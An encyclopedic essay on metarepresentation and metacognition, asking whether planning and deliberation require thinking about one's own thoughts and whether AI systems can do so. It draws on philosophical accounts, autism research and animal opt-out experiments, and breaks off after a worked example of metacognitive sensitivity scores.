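# Thinking about one's own thoughts: whether planning and deliberation require it, and whether AI systems can do it

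## Background: thinking about thoughts, planning and deliberation

People can think about their own thoughts as well as about the world. A person who believes that it will rain may also wonder whether she has good grounds for believing it. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that planning and deliberation require this capacity, so that a creature or machine without it could not properly work out what to do. Others hold that animals, young children and fairly simple computer programs plan without it. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which produce both plans and statements about their own uncertainty.

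A woman has two job offers. One pays a fifth more but is in a city where she knows nobody, and the other is close to her friends. Over a weekend, she imagines an ordinary week in each job and compares the two. She notices that she is unsure how long the commute in the new city would be, and looks it up before going further. She also asks herself whether her wish for the higher salary deserves the weight she has been giving it, since she suspects that she wants the money mainly because her brother earns that much.

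People ordinarily call all of this "thinking it over". When she compares the two weeks, she is thinking about jobs, trains and evenings with friends, but her question about the salary is about one of her own wishes. Her doubt about the commute falls between these two cases, and researchers disagree about how to describe it.

### Representations and thoughts about them

Her picture of a week in the new city is a representation. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for, or are about, other things. What a representation stands for is its content. A representation can also be right or wrong. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on *Mental Representation* gives examples: the belief that Elvis is dead is true, a visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red is accurate, and the desire to eat the moon is inappropriate.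 The woman's picture of the commute may be inaccurate. Her wish for the higher salary, like any wish, is neither true nor false, but it may be misplaced.

A metarepresentation is a representation of a representation. In his *Introduction* to a volume on the subject, Sperber (2000) distinguishes four kinds, according to whether each of the two representations is mental or public. The thought "John believes that it will rain" is a mental representation of a mental one. The thought "John said that it will rain" is a mental representation of a public one, John's words. If someone says these sentences aloud, the first is a public representation of a mental one and the second is a public representation of a public one. The debate over planning and deliberation mostly concerns thoughts about beliefs and desires, especially one's own.

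A metarepresentation, in the strict sense, represents something *as* a representation. If the woman puts one of the offer letters in a drawer, she is thinking about something that represents a salary, but she is treating it as a piece of paper. If she wonders whether the figure in the letter is a misprint, she is treating it as something that could misstate the facts. Likewise, to think of a belief as a belief is at least to allow that it may be false. That is why psychologists give such weight to whether a child can attribute a false belief to somebody. Sperber reports that many of them take success as sufficient, though perhaps not necessary, proof of a basic capacity for metarepresentation.

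Thoughts about the world are first-order thoughts, and thoughts about first-order thoughts are second-order. The woman's suspicion about why she wants the money is second-order. If she goes on to ask whether that suspicion is fair to her, she has a third-order thought. Placing one thought inside another as its object is called nesting, and in principle it has no limit. *From the general to the situated* (Georghiades, 2004), a review of research on metacognition, takes as its motto Spinoza's remark that whoever knows something knows that he knows it, and also knows that he knows that he knows. Language makes nesting easy. In the sentence "she thinks that the commute is short", the words "the commute is short" give the content of her thought, but the same words can also describe the commute. In his own chapter of the volume, *Metarepresentations in an Evolutionary Perspective*, Sperber argues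 that reusing the same expressions at every level is the only economical way to have many levels at all. Some authors call such thought "recursive", but in computing that word usually describes a procedure that calls itself, so "nesting" is the safer term.

### Metacognition and metamentation

When the woman notices her uncertainty and looks up the trains, she is using metacognition. *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) describes this as a set of skills for managing one's own thinking: deciding where to put mental effort, catching mistakes, changing an approach that isn't working, and judging whether a conclusion should stand. These skills help a person judge whether she can solve a problem or quickly recall a name, and whether her answer is likely to be true. Metacognition consists of monitoring, which is estimating how one's thinking is going, and control, which is changing it accordingly. The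 woman's doubt about her figure for the commute is an example of monitoring, and her decision to stop and check it is an example of control.

The same activity can be metacognitive or not, depending on its purpose. The developmental psychologist John Flavell, whose example Georghiades repeats, observed that a reader may ask herself questions about an article either to learn more about its subject or to find out how much she has understood. She is monitoring her own knowledge only in the second case.

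The woman's awareness that she is unsure can also be understood in two ways. She may explicitly think, "I don't know how long the journey takes", which requires the concept of knowing. Or she may feel a hesitation that sends her to the timetable without any thought about knowledge. Older definitions of metacognition as "thinking about thinking" fit the explicit thought better than the hesitation. According to the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Metacognition* (2015), many researchers now find those definitions too narrow, because monkeys and young children seem able to assess their own chances of success although they have no concept of perception or knowledge. The broader usage covers both cases and is better for comparing people with animals and machines. On this usage, evidence of metacognition is therefore not necessarily evidence of metarepresentation.

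Her question about the salary is a clearer case. It is an example of what the philosopher Radu Bogdan (2000), in *Minding Minds*, calls metamentation, which means thinking deliberately and explicitly about one's own thoughts. In his account, this requires understanding thoughts as thoughts and being able to relate them to one another and recognise those relations. The woman does both, since she treats her wish as a wish and traces it to a comparison with her brother. If she also supposes that her brother looks down on her, she is doing what Bogdan calls interpretation, which means representing how other people's minds relate to the world. Psychologists more often call this mindreading or theory of mind.

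### Planning and deliberation

Planning is choosing actions by representing and comparing their possible outcomes before acting. This definition follows current usage in cognitive science. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, write that good decisions in real environments often require people to mentally simulate the outcomes of their possible actions. The woman plans when she imagines the two weeks. Someone who always accepts the best-paid offer out of habit, without considering what will follow, makes a choice but does not plan. The definition does not require the planner to have any view about her own mind.

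Deliberation is weighing reasons to decide what to do or believe. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) describe practical reason as the capacity to settle what to do through reflection. They note that such deliberation is practical both because it concerns action and because it moves people to act. A planner can compare outcomes by a standard she never examines, such as income, whereas a deliberator may also ask whether income is the right standard.

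The word "reflection" is ambiguous, however. The woman can weigh the better pay against the nearness of her friends, which are both facts about the jobs. Or she can weigh her wish for money against her wish for company, which means thinking about her own desires. Both are natural descriptions of someone deliberating. Much of the disagreement about deliberation is over whether the first kind of thinking is enough for it.

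### Where the question came from

The idea that the mind can observe itself is ancient. The psychologist Charles Spearman, quoted by Georghiades, found it in Plato and in Aristotle, who posited a separate power by which the soul becomes aware that it sees and hears. John Locke called the mind's notice of its own operations "reflection". Flavell wrote of "metamemory" in 1971 and soon widened the term to "metacognition", which he defined in 1979 as "knowledge and cognition about cognitive phenomena". He and the educational researchers who followed him were concerned with how learners come to know and manage their own learning. They soon disagreed about what the word covered, and by 1987 the psychologist Ann Brown was calling metacognition "a many-headed monster".

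Sperber dates the wide use of the term "metarepresentation" to the late 1980s, with a few earlier appearances, and connects it with research on whether chimpanzees and young children understand other minds. In philosophy, the essays collected in Lehrer's *Metamind* (1990) share the thesis that freedom, rationality, consensus and knowledge all depend on thoughts about thoughts. Ten years later, Bogdan argued that people acquired the capacity for such thoughts by interpreting one another.

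Bogdan's book also shows how easily the claim about planning can change meaning. According to the publisher's summary of *Minding Minds*, metamentation "underpins" deliberation and the ability to think ahead. But in his introduction, Bogdan allows that higher primates and young children may be able to plan and solve problems without metamentation, and he counts planning among the abilities from which it grew. These statements conflict if "underpins" means that nobody can think ahead without metamentation, but not if it means that adults who have metamentation think ahead differently or better.

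### Three senses of "precondition"

Thinking about one's own thoughts might be part of what planning is, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. If so, comparing outcomes does not count as planning unless the planner also thinks about her own thoughts. This claim can be assessed through arguments and counterexamples, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute it because it covers every possible planner. A basic chess program compares the positions to which its moves could lead, but nothing in it represents its own states as representations. Anyone who defends the claim must therefore deny that the program plans and explain what it lacks.

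A precondition can also be something a capacity needs in order to develop. Masons need a wooden frame to build a stone arch, but the finished arch stands without it. Similarly, perhaps children have to learn to think about thoughts before they can learn to deliberate, even if adults often deliberate without doing so. The chess program is irrelevant to this claim, which is about how children develop. The relevant evidence is the order in which children acquire the two abilities, and whether children who are late with one are late with the other. If children regularly planned before they could think about thoughts, the developmental claim would fail for planning, though it might still hold for deliberation.

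Lastly, a precondition may be something a person needs in order to exercise a capacity well. A short-sighted driver can drive without glasses, but she drives badly. Likewise, the woman could have chosen a job without ever doubting her figure for the commute, but she might have chosen worse. To test a claim of this kind, researchers have to find out whether people who judge their own uncertainty accurately plan better than people who know just as much about the task but judge their uncertainty poorly. A chess program or a toddler that can plan would not refute the claim, which is only that both would plan better with more self-knowledge.

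### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, developers run enormous quantities of text through the network and adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If that probability is *p*, each adjustment aims to reduce the penalty −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. To produce text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

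The calculation passes through a stack of layers, often dozens, between input and output. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, typically thousands long, which the next layer revises using the lists for earlier tokens. These numbers are the network's activations. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, the activations depend on the text the model is processing. Researchers can record activations and alter them mid-calculation to see how the output changes. If a language model has representations in the sense defined above, the activations are the natural place to look for them. Whether some activations also stand for other states of the same model is a further, harder question.

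A model trained only to predict text will continue whatever text it is given, so developers train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts, people or automatic checks score them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many recent models also learn in this way to write out their working before they answer, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the trace can hold intermediate results, like scratch paper. The trace may not accurately reflect the calculation inside the network.

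An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps. Usually an ordinary program runs a language model in a loop. The model outputs a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text. These steps repeat until the task is finished or the program stops the model. Agents' traces often contain remarks such as "this approach is not working". In a person, such a remark would normally be a sign of monitoring. In a language model, it may come from an internal state that tracks how the task is going, but it may also come from the error message just above it or from similar sentences that people wrote in the training text.

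## What thinking about one's own thoughts requires

Bogdan's account of metamentation is partly a definition and partly a history. The definition lists what a person must be able to do in order to think about her own thoughts. The history explains how people came to be able to do it, and its central claim is that they first learned to interpret one another. Bogdan set out both in *Minding Minds* and again, more compactly, in the journal article *Developing Mental Abilities by Representing Intentionality* (2001). His argument runs roughly as follows:

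1. A person who metamentates thinks of her thought as a thought. She understands that it represents something, that it may be true or false, and that other people may represent the same thing differently.
2. She can also relate thoughts to one another and recognise the relation, for instance that one thought is an instance of another.
3. Both abilities have the same structure as things people do when they interpret one another.
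4. No other ability could have served as the model for them.
5. In evolution and in childhood, interpretation comes before metamentation, and people who have difficulty with interpretation also have difficulty with metamentation.
6. Interpretation turns into metamentation only in combination with mental rehearsal, language and a skill called topical predication, and only once a child interprets herself as well as others.

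Bogdan concludes that people's capacity for metamentation, and many of its forms, come from interpreting one another. Premises 1 and 2 are part of his definition of metamentation, and the rest are part of his history of how it arose, so a reader may accept the definition but reject the history. The definition matters more for planning and deliberation, because it specifies what a planner would have to be able to do if planning required metamentation.

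### Thinking of a thought as a thought

Two of Bogdan's examples show how much the definition requires. Someone who imagines that Vienna could have become a Turkish city is thinking about Vienna. She starts thinking about her own thought when she judges it false but not very implausible. Similarly, a child can rely on the equation *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* in every sum she does without metamentating. She metamentates when she recognises her thought as an instance of the more general thought that addition is commutative.

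Thinking about one's own thoughts requires more than having thoughts. Bogdan observes in *Why Self-Ascriptions Are Difficult and Develop Late* (2005) that a parrot can link a sound to an object without recognising that the word refers to the object. Similarly, an animal can have a belief about where food is without recognising that the belief could be wrong.

In the 2001 article, Bogdan adds that a thinker must be able to keep track of thoughts embedded in other thoughts, which he says children cannot do until after the age of seven or eight. His examples do not support this. The judgement about Vienna is one thought about another and requires no further level. The condition may hold for elaborate forms of metamentation, but applying it to all forms implies, implausibly, that six-year-olds never judge their own ideas to be silly.

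### How interpretation could turn into metamentation

According to Bogdan, to understand that somebody's attention is *about* something, an interpreter must recognise that the person is related to the world, in which direction, and to what target. Chimpanzees follow another animal's gaze, which gives them the direction, but Bogdan doubts that they identify the target as the other animal's. He thinks they look the same way and pick out whatever matters to themselves.

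Human infants get further because they share their attention with adults. From around nine months, a baby may look at a nearby toy, smile at her mother and wait for the mother to look and smile back. By about eighteen months, she can do this with more distant objects. The toy is the topic and each smile is a comment on it, which Bogdan calls topical predication. Hutto's *Predicative minds*, a review of a later book by Bogdan, explains that to predicate is to attribute one thing to another, as when we call a book exciting. This takes more than having the book and the excitement in mind at the same time. Metamentation has the same form, but its topic is a thought. In the judgement "that idea is implausible", the idea is the topic and its implausibility is the comment.

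A person can also rehearse this pattern mentally. Suppose a child wants her father to take a toy down from a shelf. If she points at the toy, he will look at it and may then fetch it. When she imagines this sequence beforehand, she can vary what he attends to, for example by imagining that he looks at the wrong shelf or thinks she wants the book. She is now thinking about a relation between a mind and the world. Once she also sees that she has such relations herself, she can think about her own thoughts in the same way. Language helps by keeping those thoughts stable enough to examine.

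Children could have followed this route, but the resemblance between the two abilities does not show that they did, because abilities can also share a structure when they solve similar problems. Bogdan admits that little is known about how the mind would transfer a structure from one ability to the other. He bases his case on the agreement between conceptual, developmental and evolutionary evidence, none of which he considers sufficient alone.

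### What follows for planning and deliberation

The publisher's summary of Bogdan's book and his own concession about apes and children suggest different answers to whether planning requires metamentation, and his 2001 article does not resolve the question. Bogdan writes there that much metamentation involves evaluation, deliberation or planning, and that "none of these would work" unless a person could comment explicitly on one thought with another. If he means all planning, his claim implies that nothing can plan unless it can think about thoughts. If he means only the planning that people do through metamentation, his claim is close to true by definition.

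The narrower reading fits his history of metamentation better, because if metamentation grew partly out of planning, some planning must have come first. In the same article, he says that interpretation seems to stimulate planning "in the social domain". This claim is only about how one kind of planning develops, the kind in which an agent has to allow for other people's reactions.

Rehearsing an action involves manipulating one's own representations. A person can alter her mental picture of the action, connect it with other pictures or describe it in a new way. Bogdan calls this re-representation. It is not metarepresentation in the strict sense, because someone can change a mental picture of a route without thinking of it as a picture that might be inaccurate.

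Bogdan's concession about apes and children covers planning and problem solving but not deliberation. In her 2004 review of his book, Lisa Bortolotti took him to hold that awareness of one's own mental states is the basis of *explicit* deliberation and self-evaluation. That is plausible for the woman with two job offers when she asks whether her wish for money deserves the weight she gives it. But premises 1 to 6 don't show that she must think about her own mind when she only compares the jobs.

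### Rival explanations

Bogdan defends premise 4, that only interpretation could have provided the model for metamentation, against four alternatives. One is that the capacity is innate and matures by itself. He replies that it appears late in childhood, mostly under the influence of language and culture. Its late appearance proves little, since adult teeth also appear late without being learned. Bogdan later attributed part of the delay to the growth of the prefrontal cortex between the ages of three and six, which is the kind of explanation someone who thinks the capacity is innate would give.

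Followers of the psychologist Jean Piaget might say that metamentation develops out of logical and mathematical reasoning, which in their view develops out of physical action. Bogdan objects that neither action nor formal reasoning gives a child anything on which to model a thought about a thought. A child can stack blocks or add numbers without representing anything as a representation. This objection is better than the reply about innateness, but Bogdan's later work on the control of movement weakens it.

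Language is a third possible requirement. If people put their thoughts into words, they can examine those words using other words. Bogdan agrees that language is necessary for making thoughts explicit, but he denies that it is sufficient. Children speak for years before they think about their own thoughts, and some autistic people, he says, have good command of language but still do not do so.

The last alternative is that planning and problem solving produce metamentation without outside help. Bogdan answers that higher primates and young children may plan without metamentating. This reply works only if some planners do not think about their thoughts, so he cannot give it and also hold that all planning requires metamentation.

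### Whether thoughts about thoughts need sentences

Two philosophers give language a larger role than Bogdan does. In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez argues that animals and infants can think but cannot think about thoughts. He reasons that a person can examine a thought only if she has it in mind in a form she is conscious of. To work out what follows from the thought, she needs that form to show its logical structure too. The brain may store thoughts in a code of its own, but nobody is conscious of such a code. Mental images are conscious but do not show logical structure. The same image of a wet street could go with the thought that the street is wet, that it has rained, or that streets get wet when it rains. Sentences of a public language meet both requirements, and Bermúdez concludes that we can think about thoughts only through them.

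Andy Clark reaches a similar view in his essay *Magic Words* (1998) by treating language as a tool. Once somebody puts a thought into words, aloud, on paper or silently, it becomes a stable object that she and other people can inspect. Clark suggests that this lets people find flaws in their own plans, learn in which situations their judgement is unreliable, and work out when they think best. He also thinks that a sentence sometimes comes first and the thought forms around it, just as mangrove seeds take root in shallow water and collect soil until an island builds up around the trees.

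The woman's estimate of her commute is a useful test. Suppose she believes that the journey will take 25 minutes because it took 25 minutes on the day of her interview, when she travelled at noon. She might correct her belief in several ways:

- She feels a slight hesitation and looks up the trains. She needs no sentence for this, but she also need not be thinking about her belief.
- She pictures the platform at eight in the morning, full of people, and her estimate goes up. An image is enough here, and it is an image of the station.
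- She realises that she believes the journey is short only because she travelled at noon.

She relates a belief to the evidence for it only in the last case, and Bermúdez's argument is convincing there. She can picture the train at noon, but the picture does not show that her belief is based on the noon train or that the noon train is poor evidence for the rush hour. Clark's point also applies, because if she writes down "25 minutes (noon train)" on Saturday, she can notice the problem on Sunday, even though she has forgotten how she arrived at the figure.

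The example also shows where each argument could fail. Bermúdez has to exclude every alternative to sentences, but the woman might draw an arrow from a sketch of the noon train to a sketch of a short journey and then cross out the arrow. If he counts such a diagram as language, his claim becomes broader and less surprising, because any system of symbols that can show how one thought bears on another would qualify. Clark shows that words make it easier to hold a thought still and criticise it. That is good evidence that people need language to think about their thoughts *well*, but someone with an excellent memory might still be able to do it less well without words.

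Bogdan denies that language is sufficient for metamentation, while Bermúdez says it is necessary, so both could be right. Philip Pettit's *When Minds Converse* (2024) combines the social and linguistic explanations by asking whether conversation could account for the distinctive capacities of the human mind. O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit's When Minds Converse*, considers Pettit's theory one of the most comprehensive "language-first" theories in recent philosophy and thinks psychologists could test its hypotheses.

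Bermúdez's view has limited consequences for planning. An animal without language could still compare two courses of action and choose the better one, but it could not ask whether its reasons for expecting a certain outcome are good.

### Whether children understand other minds first

If Bogdan's history is right, children interpret others before they interpret themselves. The evidence comes mainly from two versions of the false-belief test. In one, a man puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, and somebody moves it while he is away. The child has to say where he will look for it. In the other, the child sees a Smarties box, expects sweets, and finds pencils inside. The researcher then asks the child what she thought was in the box before it was opened.

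In both versions, the child must set aside what she now knows. Bogdan thinks the versions differ in what she can remember. She saw the man looking at the object in its old place, so she remembers him in relation to it. She never saw herself believing anything, so her memory of her own earlier belief is at best a memory of sweets. Bogdan therefore expects her to find the question about her own belief harder. He cites estimates that children can attribute false beliefs to others between the ages of three and four, and to themselves between four and five. They also understand other people's desires at about two, but at about three they still do not understand their own past desires if these have changed or gone unfulfilled. Before seven or eight, children often cannot say what they were thinking a short time ago.

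This evidence is too weak for Bogdan's argument. Bogdan himself says that most developmental psychologists believe children come to understand their own minds and other minds at about the same time. Josef Perner, a psychologist he quotes in support, claims only that children do not understand their own minds earlier than other minds. Equal timing would be consistent with Perner's claim, but it would not show that children first learn about minds from other people.

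The timing also depends on what the tests measure. In the 2001 article, Bogdan treated the representation of false belief as the beginning of metarepresentation. By *Watch Your Metastep* (2003), he had come to doubt this, arguing that a child could pass the test by linking the man to the old location through his memory of it, without thinking of him as believing something false. Eighteen-month-olds can already recognise that somebody has tried to do something and failed, and Bogdan thinks a slightly older child may see a mistaken search in much the same way. On this view, metarepresentation begins only at five or six, or later.

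In *Minding Minds*, Bogdan argued that children come to understand themselves by applying to themselves a skill they have practised on others. By 2005, he thought this unlikely. After the age of three or four, he argued, children become able to hold several conflicting representations in mind at once, such as what they see, remember and imagine. They have to keep these apart, compare them and suppress the ones they do not need. He proposed that children first get a sense of their thoughts as representations from this self-regulation, and only later describe those thoughts with the concepts they use for other people.

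In *Inside loops* (2007), Bogdan looked for the origins of this self-regulation in the control of movement. To guide an action, the brain compares incoming information about the body with a prediction of what the action should produce, and corrects any difference. A child rehearsing an action in imagination must similarly check whether her image fits the action she has in mind. Such checks could give rise to a sense that her images are *about* something. On this account, self-understanding begins with imagining future actions, which is much closer to planning than interpreting other people is. The account is also closer to Piaget's view than Bogdan's earlier reply to him suggests.

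If this later explanation is correct, Bogdan has to give up premise 4. Children may well understand others first, but they would not use that understanding as the model for thinking about themselves. Other people still have a role in Bogdan's later book, *Our Own Minds*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues there that infants' minds are directed outward first, and that infants come to think about their own minds in response to social and cultural pressures.

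### Evidence from autism

Bogdan thinks autism broadly confirms his thesis. He writes in *Minding Minds* that autistic people, even those who have mastered most of language and formal reasoning, fail at metamentation because they fail at interpretation, and possibly to the same extent. Experimenters have since compared how well autistic people judge other minds with how well they judge their own performance.

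Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, tested 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents with similar IQs and an average age of about 13. On each trial, participants saw two patches on a screen and had three seconds to choose the one with more pixels or, in another version, the lighter blue. In the explicit task, they then answered the question "Are you confident?" In the implicit task, they chose between a triangle and a circle instead. Choosing the triangle won 30 points if they had picked the right patch and lost 30 if they had not, while choosing the circle won or lost 10. In the explicit task, the same points were at stake, with "yes" equivalent to the triangle and "no" to the circle. Each task had 60 trials.

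The researchers measured each participant's metacognitive efficiency as the ratio meta-*d′*/*d′*. The denominator, *d′*, measures how well she can tell the patches apart. The numerator, meta-*d′*, measures on the same scale how well her "yes" and "no" answers, or her bets, separate her correct choices from her mistakes. Dividing by *d′* prevents people from scoring higher on metacognition just because they have sharper eyes.

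Autistic participants were significantly less accurate than the others on the explicit task but not on the implicit one. In a second experiment, non-autistic adults' confidence judgements became less accurate when they had to do a mindreading task at the same time, but their bets did not. A third experiment added other secondary tasks to rule out the possibility that any distraction would have the same effect. In an earlier study, *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (2019), Nicholson, Williams and colleagues had also found that autistic participants had difficulty only with the explicit task. They concluded that explicit monitoring and mindreading draw on the same faculty, and that the implicit task tests only first-order decisions.

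The samples limit what the first experiment of 2020 can show. The two groups differed greatly on one test of mindreading, in which participants described what two animated triangles were up to. Autistic participants scored 46 per cent on average and the others 70 per cent, a gap of 1.14 standard deviations (the effect size *d*). On a second test, reading feelings from photographs of eyes, they scored 69 and 73 per cent (*d* = 0.41), and the difference was not statistically significant. For the confidence judgements, the researchers expected a gap of 0.88, the average that a meta-analysis had found for mindreading. With 25 people in each group, they had an 86 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, but would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.5. The fact that betting did not differ significantly is therefore weak evidence that the two groups bet equally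 well.

The betting task has a further problem. If *p* is the probability that a participant has chosen the right patch, she can expect 60*p* − 30 points from the triangle and 20*p* − 10 from the circle, so the triangle is better whenever *p* is greater than one half. A pure guess between two patches is right half the time, so a participant who only wanted points would almost always choose the triangle, however unsure she was. Those who chose the circle may just have disliked losing 30 points. The explicit task had the same stakes, but participants were told to answer according to how confident they felt.

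These results support part of premise 5. People seem to use some of the same resources when they judge their own confidence explicitly and when they interpret others. The experiment with adults matters because the researchers interfered with mindreading directly instead of comparing people who may differ in many other ways. It is also some evidence against Bogdan's later view that self-understanding has a separate source, although he allowed that understanding oneself and understanding others may merge as children grow up.

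The results do not show that interpretation comes first, because a single faculty for thinking about both one's own mind and other people's would produce the same pattern. So would an underlying difficulty with self-monitoring that made it harder to understand others, a possibility that Nicholson and colleagues say they did not test directly. Williams, Lind and Happé (2009), in *Metacognition may be more impaired than mindreading in autism*, favoured a single mechanism that accesses oneself and others in different ways. If metacognition is more impaired, as their title suggests it may be, autistic people have more difficulty thinking about their own minds than we would expect from their difficulty interpreting others.

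Bogdan's claim that autistic people do not become reflexive thinkers goes well beyond this evidence. A lower average score on confidence judgements is a difference of degree, in a task where participants answer "yes" or "no" about a patch of pixels. Nobody in these experiments had to evaluate one thought by means of another, which is what metamentation involves. The experimenters did not measure planning or deliberation either. Bogdan's own description of autism suggests that planning does not strictly require metamentation, because he allows that autistic people with reasonable language might be able to rehearse actions mentally without metamentating normally.

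## Monitoring one's thinking without the concept of a thought

Nicholson and colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic children a betting task in which a child could do well without thinking about her confidence, as long as she bet high more often when she was right. Many psychologists would still call this metacognition. If they are right, a creature may be able to notice that an estimate is shaky, and check it before acting, without having the concept of an estimate. It might then get much of the benefit of self-monitoring when it plans, without metamentation.

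### The loop of monitoring and control

The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens divided thinking into two levels. At the object level, a person works on a task, such as learning a list of French words. At the meta level, she has a simplified model of how that work is going. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level, and control carries instructions back.

Suppose a student covers the English side of her French vocabulary list and tries to remember what *grenouille* means. The answer comes slowly, and she senses that she will forget it by morning. She studies the word for another minute and tries again. This time the answer comes at once, so she moves on. Deciding when to stop thinking about a plan, which computer scientists call metareasoning, works the same way.

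Monitoring and control can each fail. The student's monitoring fails if she rereads the list until every word looks familiar and mistakes this familiarity for knowledge. If she realises that she hasn't learned a word but turns the page anyway, her control has failed. An observer who cannot ask how confident she is can detect good monitoring only if she acts on it. Experimenters who work with animals therefore give them a way to act on their uncertainty.

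Nelson and Narens's scheme doesn't specify what the model at the meta level consists of. It could be the thought "I don't know this word yet" or a feeling of effort.

### Proust's case for two separate functions

In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), the philosopher Joëlle Proust holds that animals can assess their own cognitive states without knowing that they have minds, as Langland-Hassan explains in the commentary *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* They do so through what she calls noetic feelings, such as the feeling of being unsure. Proust calls this procedural metacognition and describes it as know-how that people share with a few other species. Analytic metacognition, in contrast, uses concepts such as belief and knowledge.

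Proust argues that metacognition and metarepresentation have different functions, because each has properties that the other lacks. She finds three properties only in metacognition. They are easiest to see if we imagine the woman with two job offers trying to recall her interviewer's name:

- **Causal contiguity.** Her sense that the name is about to come to her is an effect of the attempt to remember that it concerns. If she thinks that her brother has forgotten the name, nothing in his memory needs to have caused her thought.
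- **Epistemic transparency.** If she knows the name, she can normally tell that she knows it. Her brother might know it without her being able to tell.
- **Procedural reflexivity.** She finds out whether she can remember the name by starting to remember it, so the process itself provides the evidence about how it is going. To judge whether her brother remembers it, she needs facts about him, such as whether he ever met the interviewer.

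Two other properties belong only to metarepresentation:

- **Open-ended recursivity**, or unlimited nesting. The woman can think that her brother thinks that she believes he looks down on her, and she can add further levels for as long as she can keep track of them. A feeling of doubt does not have levels that she can add to in this way.
- **Inferential promiscuity.** A thought can combine with any other thought to yield a conclusion. If she realises that she believes the commute is short only because she travelled at noon, and then learns that the recruiter also travelled at noon, she can infer that his estimate is no better than hers. A hesitation may send her to the timetable, but she cannot use it as a premise.

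The first three contrasts look sharp partly because they compare the woman's own memory with her brother's. A thought about her own present belief might well be an effect of that belief. Proust can reply that metarepresentation does not need this causal link, since the woman can also think about a belief she gave up years ago. This supports Proust's view that the two functions are distinct, but it does not show that they operate separately when someone thinks about what she is thinking now. Proust herself accepts that people can redescribe a metacognitive feeling in a metarepresentation, for example by saying "I'm not sure".

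### Animals that may decline a test

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested two male rhesus monkeys using four images a day. On each trial, a monkey saw an image on a touchscreen, followed by a delay. On two-thirds of the trials, it could then choose whether to take a memory test, and on the rest it had to take the test. If it picked out the image it had seen, it received a food it liked, but if it picked another image, it received nothing. Declining the test always earned it a food it liked less.

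A monkey that can tell whether it remembers should decline memory tests more often after long delays, when its memory is weaker. It should also do better on tests it chooses than on forced tests, which include some it would have declined. Hampton found both patterns, and the advantage on chosen tests was largest after long delays. The monkeys had to choose before the test images appeared, so they could not have been reacting to how hard the test looked.

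Jonathon Crystal and A. L. Foote adapted this design for rats in 2007, in an experiment that Crystal (2019) describes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*. A rat heard a noise lasting 2 to 8 seconds, then had to press one lever if it was short (up to 3.62 seconds) and another if it was long (4.42 seconds or more). The rat got six food pellets for a correct press and none for a wrong one. Before the levers appeared, it could sometimes decline the test and get three pellets by putting its nose into an opening. The three rats whose results Crystal shows declined more often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long. Their accuracy also fell more steeply towards that boundary when they could not decline.

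Guessing between the two levers earns three pellets on average, the same as declining, so the rats that declined may have preferred a certain reward to a gamble. The bets in Nicholson and colleagues' experiment raise much the same problem.

Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace avoided this problem in 2007 by making guesses much less likely to succeed. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox, summarises one of their tests. Rhesus monkeys saw six pictures, and then had to find one of them among nine. After answering, a monkey touched one of two icons. Touching the high-confidence icon earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while touching the low-confidence icon earned a small reward either way. A guess is right one time in nine, so a guessing monkey does better with the low-confidence icon unless the large reward is worth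 more than nine times the small one. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

Kornell and colleagues also had monkeys touch the longest of nine lines. An animal could learn to choose the safe icon whenever the two longest lines were nearly equal, but that rule is about lines rather than its own uncertainty, and it is useless when the task changes to remembering pictures. The monkeys nevertheless used the icons appropriately as soon as they met the new material. A later paper, *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2011), reports that six monkeys continued to decline appropriately across several tests designed to rule out learned external cues.

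Results from other species are more mixed. Dolphins have used an opt-out appropriately, but Langland-Hassan notes that pigeons and capuchin monkeys have seemed unable or unwilling to do so. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (2023) reports that rats looked behind them for a cue more often in a task that required it than in one that did not. But *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, a pilot study of four rats from the same year, found no evidence that they sought information in advance. Such failures are only weak evidence against self-monitoring, because an animal that can monitor itself may still not work out what the experimenter's apparatus is for.

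### How closely confidence tracks mistakes

These experiments show that an animal's choices follow its chances of success, but not how closely. When an animal declines a trial, it gives no answer, so researchers can't check whether it would have been wrong. Hampton therefore had to compare chosen tests with forced ones. If a subject answers every question and then expresses confidence, as Kornell's monkeys did, researchers can measure its metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

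Suppose Anna and Ben each look at 200 patterns of dots, half dense and half sparse. For each pattern, they say which kind it is and whether they are sure. Each of them correctly identifies 80 dense patterns and 80 sparse ones, and each says "sure" 110 times.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" when right | 100 of 160 | 94 of 160 |
| "Sure" when wrong | 10 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Accuracy when sure | 91% | 85% |
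| Accuracy when unsure | 67% | 73% |
| *d′* | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| meta-*d′* | 1.60 | 0.79 |
| M-ratio | 0.95 | 0.47 |

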